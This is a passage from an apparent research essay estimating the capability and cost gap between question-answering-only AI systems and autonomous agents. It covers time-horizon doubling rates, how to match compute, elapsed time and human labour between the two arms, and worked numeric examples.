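Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If D is the doubling time, the gap in months is

lag = D × log2(agent's horizon / restricted system's horizon)

A fourfold gap is two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the restricted system is 7.2 months behind agents.

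A lag in months suits questions about competition because developers already measure their lead over rivals and their release schedules in months. With a seven-month lag, a company a year ahead of its rivals would still be five months ahead of their agents, while a company level with them would be selling something as capable as the agents they offered seven months earlier. The lag and Leike's time-to-deployment tax can also be added together. If the restricted system needs three months of extra alignment work before release, it comes out about ten months behind.

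A gap in months is a poor measure of what a customer loses, though. If last year's agents could already do a customer's work, that customer may not mind a system that is seven months behind.

The calculation assumes that both systems improve at the same steady pace. Without that assumption, the lag could mean either the time since agents had a 2-hour horizon, which depends on how fast agents have improved, or the time until the restricted system reaches 8 hours, which depends on how fast restricted systems will improve. If the horizon of restricted systems doubled only every seven months, they would need 14 months to reach the agent's present level, and agents would have improved further by then.

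Progress may not stay steady even for agents. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. When progress speeds up, the same fourfold gap takes fewer months to close.

The lag in months also depends heavily on the choice of trend. In its January update, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, which would make a fourfold gap equal to about 13 months. For cybersecurity tasks, *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, which would make the same gap equal to 9.4 months. That estimate allowed the models 2.5 million tokens per task. On models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens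 than with 2.5 million, which would shorten the lag for a given horizon gap by more than a third.

Ramez Naam doubts that such trends describe real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If both systems' horizons shrank by the same factor, that alone wouldn't change the lag, but slower growth would lengthen it. An estimate for everyday office or research work should therefore use a doubling time from that kind of work, if one exists.

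The formula also treats every fourfold gap as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A gap between 5 and 20 minutes may reflect very little difference in ability. For tasks shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 30, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so a gap between 2 and 8 hours is safer to convert. METR's older suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it offers no evidence about horizons of weeks.

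Measurement error is the more immediate problem. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, and at the current doubling time each factor of two equals 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a worse case: Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, which spans 13 months. A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the same model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, a difference of 2.7 months.

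Some of these errors cancel when both arms attempt the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, both horizons are too long by that factor and their ratio is still correct. METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, which is sensible for individual horizons but ignores this cancellation. To calculate a confidence interval for the gap, an experimenter should resample the tasks many times and refit both arms to each sample.

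An experimenter can also find the lag without using horizons, by running older agents on the same tasks at the same budget and finding the one whose score matches the restricted system's. That agent's release date gives the lag. This method needs no human completion times or assumed doubling rate, but the old models must still be available, and the experimenter must choose whether to give them today's scaffolds or the ones they had at release.

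## Matching the compute each system may use

A score curve needs a unit of compute, and the two systems can be matched on model calls, tokens, dollars or arithmetic operations. The choice greatly changes the results because the systems use a model differently. A restricted system reads a question once and writes one long reply, while an agent makes dozens of short calls, and the model reads everything that has happened so far at each one.

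### Calls, tokens, dollars and operations

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), a study of agents that turn a textbook into formal mathematics, gives a formula for how much text an agent reads. If an agent takes T turns and each adds m tokens to the transcript, the model reads about m × T(T + 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the reading. Providers reduce the expense with caching, which means they store the work already done on a piece of text and charge much less when the next call begins with it.

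Suppose the web shop's agent takes 40 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. By the end, the model has read 1.64 million tokens, only 80,000 of them new, and written 20,000. The restricted system receives a 30,000-token question containing the relevant code and writes 10,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The table shows how many of these answers use as much as one agent run. The token counts are invented, but the prices are real May prices for GPT-5.4 mini. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) lists them as $0.75 per million tokens for new input, $0.075 for cached input and $4.50 for output.

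| Unit | One agent run | Answers for the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens read or written | 1.66 million | 41 |
| Model calls | 40 | 40 |
| Dollars, without caching | $1.32 | 19 |
| New input and output tokens | 100,000 | 7 |
| Dollars, with caching | $0.27 | 5 |

An experimenter could let the restricted system answer 5 times or 41 times and truthfully report equal compute in both cases.

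Published work uses several of these conventions. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make programs run faster, can count cached input in full, not at all, or at a tenth of the normal rate (the default). Calls are the crudest unit, since one call may be a single shell command or an hour of reasoning. "Attempts" are also ambiguous. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, points out that an attempt can be one model call, a long repair session or a whole pipeline.

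Dollar cost is the measure closest to what a buyer cares about, but it also depends on pricing details unrelated to ability. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), the same set of agent runs cost $3,114 at list price and $1,394 with caching, which covered about 64% of the input. The price can also rise with input length. On the price list in *h1*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles once a call contains more than 200,000 input tokens, and the higher rate applies to the entire call. Pasting a large codebase into one question would trigger that rate, while having an agent open a few files at a time might not.

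For the same reason, the agent can be the cheaper system. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) compared two agents that explored software repositories themselves with single model calls. With Claude Sonnet, the agents cost 2.5 to 3.2 times as much as the single calls on average. But once the material prepared for the single call exceeded about 30,000 tokens, the cheaper agent cost less than the single call, because it didn't have to read everything.

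A scientist who wants to know how much computing a result took would naturally count operations. In the web shop example, an operation count would probably be close to the figure in the row for new tokens, since a cached token needs no second pass through the model. But *Think or Remember* (2026) explains that every later token still has to attend to the cached token, so the work per token grows with the transcript. The larger obstacle is that companies with closed models rarely disclose what an outsider would need to count operations, so *h1* uses prices instead.

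Even token counts can be unreliable when a provider hides the model's reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats the provider's counts of thinking tokens as unreliable and matches the requested budgets instead. Requested and actual use can differ widely. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's budget was raised from 100 to 10,000 tokens, one of the paper's counts rose only from 89 to 1,267.

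Token counts also leave out the agent's tools. An agent that rents a graphics processor for an hour to test its code may spend more on the processor than on the model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) accounts for this with six tallies: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent samples, and calls to outside tools and checkers. The experimenter chooses which tallies to match before seeing any results, and compares them one at a time without adding them up.

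PACE also has a rule for when exact matching is impossible, as it usually is. The rule was designed for teams of cooperating agents, but it also applies here. To show that the agent has no advantage, the experimenter needs a restricted system that scores at least as well while using no more of any matched resource. To show that the agent does have an advantage over a particular restricted system, the experimenter must give that system at least as much of every matched resource and find that it still scores lower. If the agent scores higher but used more of a matched resource, the result is undetermined. Such cases are common. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single quick answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could sample several answers.

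### How researchers began to control for cost

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made an early case for controlling for cost when comparing AI agents. They reran three coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these, "warming", asked the model again whenever its code failed the problem's example tests, up to five times, and made the output slightly more random each time. Warming's accuracy wasn't significantly different from that of the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third over 50 times as much.

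Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these agents whether planning, reflection and debugging make a model better at programming, because the developers hadn't compared the agents with simple retries. HumanEval is easy by today's standards, and Kapoor and colleagues thought these techniques might help more on harder software tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend different units for two purposes. A researcher who wants to know why one design works better should match the amount of computing each design uses, because prices change and large companies get economies of scale. A customer choosing a product should compare dollars. By the same reasoning, a study of what an AI loses when it may only answer questions should use dollars to predict whether customers would leave for a competitor's agent, and tokens or operations to find out whether acting helps the model solve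 problems. They also advise publishing token counts along with dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices.

One of their examples shows that a restricted system's cost depends on how people ask questions. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about long novels, loads a novel into the model and asks all the questions about it at once. Measured this way, retrieving only the relevant passages costs half as much as reading the whole book. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and then retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much. Caching would narrow that difference today, but only for questions asked while the novel is still in the cache.

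By 2026 a public leaderboard used this kind of accounting. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They plotted accuracy against both dollars and tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Prices also changed quickly, and OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release.

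Higher spending often brought little or no gain in accuracy. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. In 21 of 36 tests, setting a model to reason harder left its accuracy the same or lower. In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.6% on questions about a collection of PDFs when it worked as a simple search agent. In a freer scaffold, where it could write programs to process the documents, it scored 70.5% after reading over 270 million input tokens at a cost of $850. Equal budgets therefore don't make a comparison fair if one system's budget goes to work that doesn't improve its answers.

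### Budgets that are too small

A shared budget can also be unfair if it is too small for one of the systems. The most detailed evidence comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Its main experiment tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4). Every model attempted each task ten times in the same simple scaffold.

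The models had a command line and Python on TerminalBench (jobs done in a terminal), SWE-Bench Pro (real software issues) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). On the other two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical replies graded against doctors' criteria), they only had a tool for submitting an answer. The runs on these two are close to what a restricted system does, except that the model could keep revising and resubmitting.

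When a transcript grew too long, the scaffold replaced its older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 times, but a run ended early if its answers repeated one another. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer.

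The table shows how much average scores rose between the largest typical budget and the raised one, with both kinds of run combined.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
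| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. For the two software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the typical budgets from time and turn limits, because the leaderboards don't set token limits. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cost cap.

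An experimenter who used these defaults could easily give the restricted system too little compute. Suppose the restricted system gets 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam and the agent gets 5 million. The extra tokens alone could add about 12 points to the agent's score, or 8.3 if nobody tells it whether its answers are right. The study would wrongly attribute those points to the restriction. The same mismatch would matter little on HealthBench, where every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

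The opposite error, giving the agent too little compute, is more likely on long tasks. In a blog post, AISI compared how many tokens agents need with how long skilled people take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's job, and billions on a week's job. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks where Branwen expects acting to help most. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model in the study completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

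The resulting error can be large. AISI puts the best agents' time horizon for 80% reliability at about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a restricted system gained nothing from the larger allowance, a study with the smaller cap would understate the agent's lead by a factor of seven. AISI earlier estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress.

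An experimenter can test whether a budget is large enough by checking whether the score is still rising at the end of it. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log10(2), or about 0.3, to get points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if this is below one point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this test, 10 million tokens weren't enough on TerminalBench for any of the six models. If either arm fails the test, the study should report the gap as a curve that stops at the largest budget tested.

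Results also depend on how a system divides its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, raising the share of tasks solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. On the three benchmarks with a persistent environment, where the model builds on files and results from earlier steps, the share rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets. Newer models generally gained less from splitting.

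Part of the HealthBench gain may come from errors by the judge model. HealthBench has no exact answers, so this comparison counted a reply as a success if the judge scored it above a threshold. The judge made large errors, about as often too generous as too harsh. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true for an average, but a method that needs only one success in ten benefits from the generous errors and loses little from the harsh ones. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the judge there almost never accepted a wrong answer.

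### Sixteen answers or one agent run

If independent attempts help so much, many cheap answers might beat one expensive agent. Dong and Shigida (2026) tested this in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, using 216 Codeforces programming-contest problems newer than the models to avoid memorised solutions. Each arm of the experiment had a budget of $2 per problem. In the first, the model wrote complete solutions independently until one succeeded or the money ran out. The second gave the whole budget to a single run of SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model write, compile and run code. The third split the budget between three separate SWE-agent runs.

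Repeated sampling solved more problems than either agent arm at every budget, for every model and level of difficulty. It also solved more when Dong and Shigida matched the number of calls instead, up to 50 per problem. Caching reduced the cost of rereading the agent's transcript, but on one easy problem that they studied closely, the agent's cost still grew with nearly the square of the number of calls.

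Contest problems suit this strategy because the question contains everything the solver needs, and the hard part is usually finding one good idea. When the agent failed, the most common weakness was a slow algorithm. In other failed runs, it kept adjusting an approach that couldn't work, whereas a fresh attempt may start from a better idea. Dong and Shigida note that they tested only one agent scaffold and that a better-adapted one might do better. Their models are also old by now. For example, o3 dates from April 2025.

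They also derive a measure for choosing between methods on a fixed budget. Let one attempt succeed with probability p and cost c dollars. A budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and if these are independent, the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)^(C/c) = e^(−rC), where r = −ln(1 − p)/c

The chance of at least one success is then 1 − e^(−rC), so the method with the larger r is better. Mixing methods doesn't help. Each dollar spent on a method lowers the logarithm of the total failure probability by that method's r, so every dollar should go to the method with the highest r. (This ignores the fact that nobody can buy a fraction of an attempt, which matters only when the budget is small.)

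Take an answer that succeeds 10% of the time and costs $0.05, and an agent run that succeeds 60% of the time and costs $0.80. These are invented numbers:

| | p | c | r = −ln(1 − p)/c | Chance of success with $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.10 | $0.05 | 2.11 | 81% (sixteen answers) |
| Agent run | 0.60 | $0.80 | 1.15 | 60% (one run) |

If a benchmark gave each system one attempt, the restricted system would score 50 points lower than the agent. At equal spending, it is 21 points ahead. It would already beat the agent with nine answers, which cost $0.45.

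A more familiar measure is c/p, the average cost of one success if the buyer can keep trying without limit. The answers also do better on this measure, at $0.50 against $1.33, but the two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose a better agent succeeds 90% of the time for $0.50. Its c/p is about $0.56, slightly worse than the answer's. But if the buyer has exactly $0.50 to spend, the agent is the better choice, because the same money buys ten answers and at least one of them is right only 65% of the time. Use of r is therefore right for a buyer with a fixed budget, and c/p for one who can always pay for another try.

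The choice of unit affects these results. In the earlier web shop example, one agent run with caching cost as much as 5 answers but used as many total tokens as 41. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with 5 answers and 99% with 41.

The formula applies to one problem at a time and gives the wrong result if an experimenter uses an average over a whole benchmark. Suppose the 10% average comes from a model that has a 20% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Sixteen answers then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, about 49% in total, so the agent scores higher. A study therefore has to sample many answers to each problem and measure how success grows, instead of extrapolating from the average score for one attempt.

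### Who picks the right answer

Dong and Shigida count a problem as solved if the Codeforces judge accepts any of the attempts. The judge therefore picks the right answer from many, without making mistakes or using any of the compute budget. Their agent had the same advantage, since it could submit code, read the verdict and try again. The comparison between the two arms was therefore even, but it doesn't show how well repeated answers would work without such a judge.

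Sixteen answers with a 10% success rate include 1.6 correct ones on average, but without a selector, picking one at random still succeeds only 10% of the time. If the agent's 60% refers to the one result it returns, a selector would have to find a correct answer in about 74% of the sets that contain one to match the agent. The selector also has to be cheap. If checking an answer costs as much as writing it, $0.80 buys only eight checked answers, which succeed 57% of the time even if the checks are perfect. Paying people to check would usually cost far more.

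In the web shop, the software's tests could select a patch, provided they catch the double shipments and the safety policy lets a program run the candidates. The "warming" method used tests this way on HumanEval. Majority voting needs no tests. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit includes, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a vote among five. But voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one, which is unlikely when each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct.

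In AISI's runs on Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer, whereas feedback prompted it to keep looking. People with a hard question usually can't provide this feedback, because if they could tell whether an answer was right, they wouldn't need to ask.

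Even the 9.3 points come partly from how the runs were scored. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, although the model had no way of knowing which one. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that a judge model could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks.

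Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, it had no statistically clear effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. On all three, models could run code and see some of their own mistakes. A judge left out of the budget may therefore help a system without tools far more than an agent, even if both have it, and make the loss from the restriction look too small. The experimenter can score the restricted system's answers twice, once with a perfect selector, to find the best score those answers could support, and once with a selector that the safety policy would allow and the customer would have. The experimenter should use only the second score to measure the loss, and count that selector against the budget.

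## Matching elapsed time

Two systems that use the same compute can finish hours apart. A provider can generate sixteen answers to one question in parallel, whereas an agent usually takes its steps one after another. A restricted system may also have to wait for a person to try each answer. Token counts and dollar costs don't include this delay.

### Three clocks

An experimenter can time a task in three ways:

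- Machine working time is how long models and tools run, added up over all parallel copies.
- Active time is how long a person spends on the task, for example reading an answer, running a command and reporting the result.
- Calendar time runs from the request to the finished result, including lunch breaks, nights and weekends.

Sixteen one-minute answers generated in parallel use sixteen minutes of machine time but one minute of calendar time. If the web shop's programmer leaves a patch unread for an hour and then spends two minutes applying it, the active time is two minutes and the calendar time is 62. The shop pays wages for active time, but customers and competitors notice calendar time.

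Published running times are often closer to machine time. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate cyberattacks, excludes scheduling delays, earlier attempts and the analyst's later review from its running times. Even so, the times varied with the scaffold. The same model covered 29.6% of the evidence in both Codex and a rival scaffold, but took a median of 8.4 minutes in Codex and 4.1 in the other.

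### Parallel answers and sequential steps

Even without tools or people, a method can use more compute and still finish sooner. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 32 billion parameters 500 competition mathematics problems. The model either reasoned in one long chain or wrote many answers at once, with the final answer chosen by majority vote. To reach the same accuracy, voting used about nine times as many tokens but was 1.6 times as fast. At each step, the processor has to load the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Loading them once is enough to write the next token of every answer, so sixteen answers take almost the same time per step as one.

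With 64 parallel answers, Wang and colleagues found little further gain in accuracy and slightly longer delays. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on problems a model seldom solves, each additional success often takes exponentially more compute.

An agent can't split a single run in this way, because each action depends on the result of the one before. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) lists typical running times of 5 to 30 minutes for web research and an hour for a chess game between two agents. Its method shortened such runs by up to 20% by having a faster model guess the next result, so the agent could start the following step early. Another method, from *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), runs several whole attempts at once, which reduces elapsed time but uses more compute.

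### A 40-step task

Call one answer from the model, together with whatever a person does with it, a round. The calendar time for a task is then

T = Σ (mᵢ + hᵢ + wᵢ) + E

where mᵢ is the model's time in round i, hᵢ is the person's handling time, wᵢ is the time spent waiting for that person, and E is the length of any experiment that must run in either arm.

Suppose a task has 40 steps, such as searching a file, editing it or running the tests, and the model takes 30 seconds on each. The times below are invented and in minutes.

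| Arrangement | Rounds | Model | Handling | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step-by-step relay, person ready | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Step-by-step relay, person busy | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 400 |
| Scripts of five steps, person busy | 8 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 96 |

With the same busy person, the restricted system takes 20 times as long as the agent if it sends one step at a time, but only 4.8 times as long if it sends scripts of five steps. The model could also guess ahead and draft its next answer while the person runs the tests, but even perfect guesses would save at most 20 of the 400 minutes.

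If the task also includes a 10-hour experiment, such as training a small model, the agent takes 620 minutes and the relay with a ready person takes 700. The ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1, though the restricted system still finishes 80 minutes later. This assumes someone is there when the experiment ends. If it ends at 3 a.m. and nobody reads the result until 9 a.m., the restricted system takes 1,060 minutes, or 1.7 times as long as the agent.

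### Sending several steps at once

An experimenter who builds the restricted arm by inserting a person after every action in an agent's log will probably overstate the number of rounds, because agents have little reason to combine steps. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work, and found that the agents made only 1.2 tool calls per step on average.

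*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested batching on desktop tasks, 108 in all, that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 took 190.5 rounds per task when it could send only one action at a time, and 103 when it could send several. It also completed slightly more tasks with batching, 20.6% compared with 18.5%. It sent 4.7 actions per round, but rounds fell by less than half because it used two and a half times as many actions in total. If batching only halved the rounds in the 40-step task, to 20 rounds of 12 minutes, the work would take 240 minutes instead of 96.

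The 96-minute total also depends on a person being able to check a five-step script as quickly as a single step. If checking takes two minutes per step, the total rises to 160 minutes. Someone who runs the script without reading it saves the checking time but lets the AI take five unreviewed actions, which a safety policy may forbid.

When people are slow to reply, the restricted system should also spend longer on each answer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar trade-off in *Timely Machine* by adding delays to each move in four text adventure games. When the delay is much longer than the model's own thinking time, the number of moves is roughly the time budget divided by the delay. With no delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion on one game because its speed let it make more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best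 on all four games.

A person who adds 9.5 minutes to every round causes a far longer delay than any in those games. In the 400-minute relay, letting the model reason for three minutes per round instead of 30 seconds would save time if it cut the rounds from 40 to fewer than 32. The same change would make each of the agent's steps six times as long. Using the agent's reasoning settings in both arms may therefore make the restricted system look slower than it needs to be.

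### How long people take to reply

Zhu and colleagues measured the gap before each message a developer sent. These gaps made up 92.3% of elapsed session time, or 64.3% if each gap is capped at an hour. The median gap was only 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes. One gap in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than 13.9 hours.

The choice of average matters greatly in a relay because the gaps add up. Forty median gaps take 56 minutes, while forty mean gaps take 31 hours. With the one-hour cap, the mean falls to about 7 minutes and the total to about five hours. The mean is the right average for estimating a total, but the uncapped mean is probably too high for a relay because it includes sessions that people left open for days. The developers were also deciding what to ask next, so someone employed to carry out answers would presumably reply sooner, at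 least during working hours.

Participants in a laboratory study can make the delay look too short. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded people working alongside a web agent. On standard tasks, the agent ran for an average of 93.1 seconds and people intervened for 23.9 seconds. These participants had to watch the agent continuously and be ready to step in. If a study's restricted arm uses people this attentive, w will be close to zero, and the study will understate the delay in an office where staff have other work and go home at night. An experimenter can measure handling time in the laboratory but should take waiting times from a real workplace.

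It is also unclear whether the 93 seconds of watching should count as active time. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that an agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so a person who turns to something else still has to keep checking on it. Hands-on time and watching time are best recorded separately.

### Tool delay

Agents also have to wait for tools, such as tests and searches, to finish. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took between 13% and 48% of running time, depending on the tasks and scaffold. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), local tools took 39% of the time in coding and 62% when agents answered questions from a local document collection. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents spent most of their time inside the model, while *From LLM Inference to Agentic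 Workloads* (2026) found the opposite for its ten applications.

The type of work explains some of this variation, and a few slow calls can make up most of the total. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, tools took about 60% of agents' response time, and the 4% of calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), preparing the agent and its isolated environment took 31% to 48% of total task time, so including this start-up time for only one arm could seriously distort a comparison.

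Tool delay lowers the time ratio if both arms wait for the same tools. The web shop's test suite takes the same time whether the agent or the programmer starts it. If every step in the 40-step task also required a two-minute tool run, the agent would take 100 minutes and the relay with a ready person would take 180 minutes. The ratio would be 1.8 instead of 5.

### Giving both systems the same deadline

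A deadline also limits how many tokens a system can write. If a model writes v tokens per second and spends a share g of its time writing, it can produce v × g × D tokens in D seconds. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for agents working on four scientific tasks with limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The last two columns below apply the median figures to a full 20-minute run.

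| Model | Tokens per second | Time spent writing | Tokens as an agent | Tokens without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 127 | 30% | 46,000 | 152,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 | 45% | 38,000 | 84,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 27% | 27,000 | 101,000 |

With the same deadline, Claude Sonnet 5 could write almost four times as many tokens when restricted to answering questions as when acting as an agent, even without parallel answers. Comparing different models adds another imbalance, since the small Qwen model writes nearly twice as fast as the large one. Speed also varies with the load on the provider's computers. For this reason, *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) replaces the clock with a fixed rate of tokens per second and estimates people's reply times from typing speed. This makes a test easier to repeat, but the estimate leaves out time people spend away from the keyboard.

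Short deadlines can distort average scores by excluding runs that don't finish. In the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, 19.3% of runs ran out of time and received no score. With longer limits, the two smaller models finished more often, but the average score of their finished runs fell, partly because weaker runs also finished. Averaging only finished runs could therefore make extra time look harmful. Researchers should count unfinished runs as failures or report the completion rate next to the score.

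One deadline is rarely enough, because some models benefit much more from extra time than others. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the time limit affected Claude Sonnet 5's scores more than any other setting they varied, while for the largest Qwen model the information in the prompt mattered most. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first result and improving it over time are different abilities. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits both time and tokens, and stops a run when either runs out. An experimenter who uses both limits should report which one stopped each arm, since an agent may run out of tokens while the restricted system is still waiting for a person.

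Asking an agent to work until the deadline doesn't ensure that it uses the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Some of the runs that ended on time included no useful work at the end. Among 158 Astra runs whose logs were clear enough to classify, 14 appeared to finish the task and then slept. The longest request for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks. An agent given eight hours to match a slow human relay may therefore finish its useful work in the first hour, so the study should record when each system's result last improved as well as when the run ended.

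## Whether and how to count human labour

When a restricted system takes longer than an agent to finish a job, much of the difference may be somebody's working time, which an employer has to pay for. People do up to five kinds of work around either system:

- specifying the job, including gathering the material the system needs
- relaying text between the system and the place where the work happens
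- executing the answer, for example by applying a patch and running the tests
- checking whether the result is right
- repairing or redoing whatever is wrong

An agent takes over the relaying and executing. It also takes over some of the specifying, because it can find the relevant files itself. The user still has to check and repair the result, unless they just trust it. Waiting for a person delays the work but adds no labour. The table gives invented averages, in minutes, for one bug in the web shop. A faulty patch takes 20 minutes to repair. The restricted system's patches work as delivered 50% of the time, and the agent's 75%.

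| Work | Restricted system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 8 | 5 |
| Relaying | 6 | 0 |
| Executing | 6 | 0 |
| Checking | 10 | 10 |
| Repairing | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

Suppose also that computing costs $0.25 per bug with the restricted system and $1 with the agent, and that a programmer costs $1 a minute.

### Four accounting rules

An experimenter could apply any of four rules to these figures, with quite different results.

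| Rule | Restricted system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore people: patches that work as delivered, and computing cost | 50%, $0.25 | 75%, $1.00 |
| Price people's hours: total cost per fixed bug | $40.25 | $21.00 |
| Fix people's hours: bugs fixed in eight hours | 12 | 24 |
| Leave out oversight: minutes of work other than checking | 30 | 10 |

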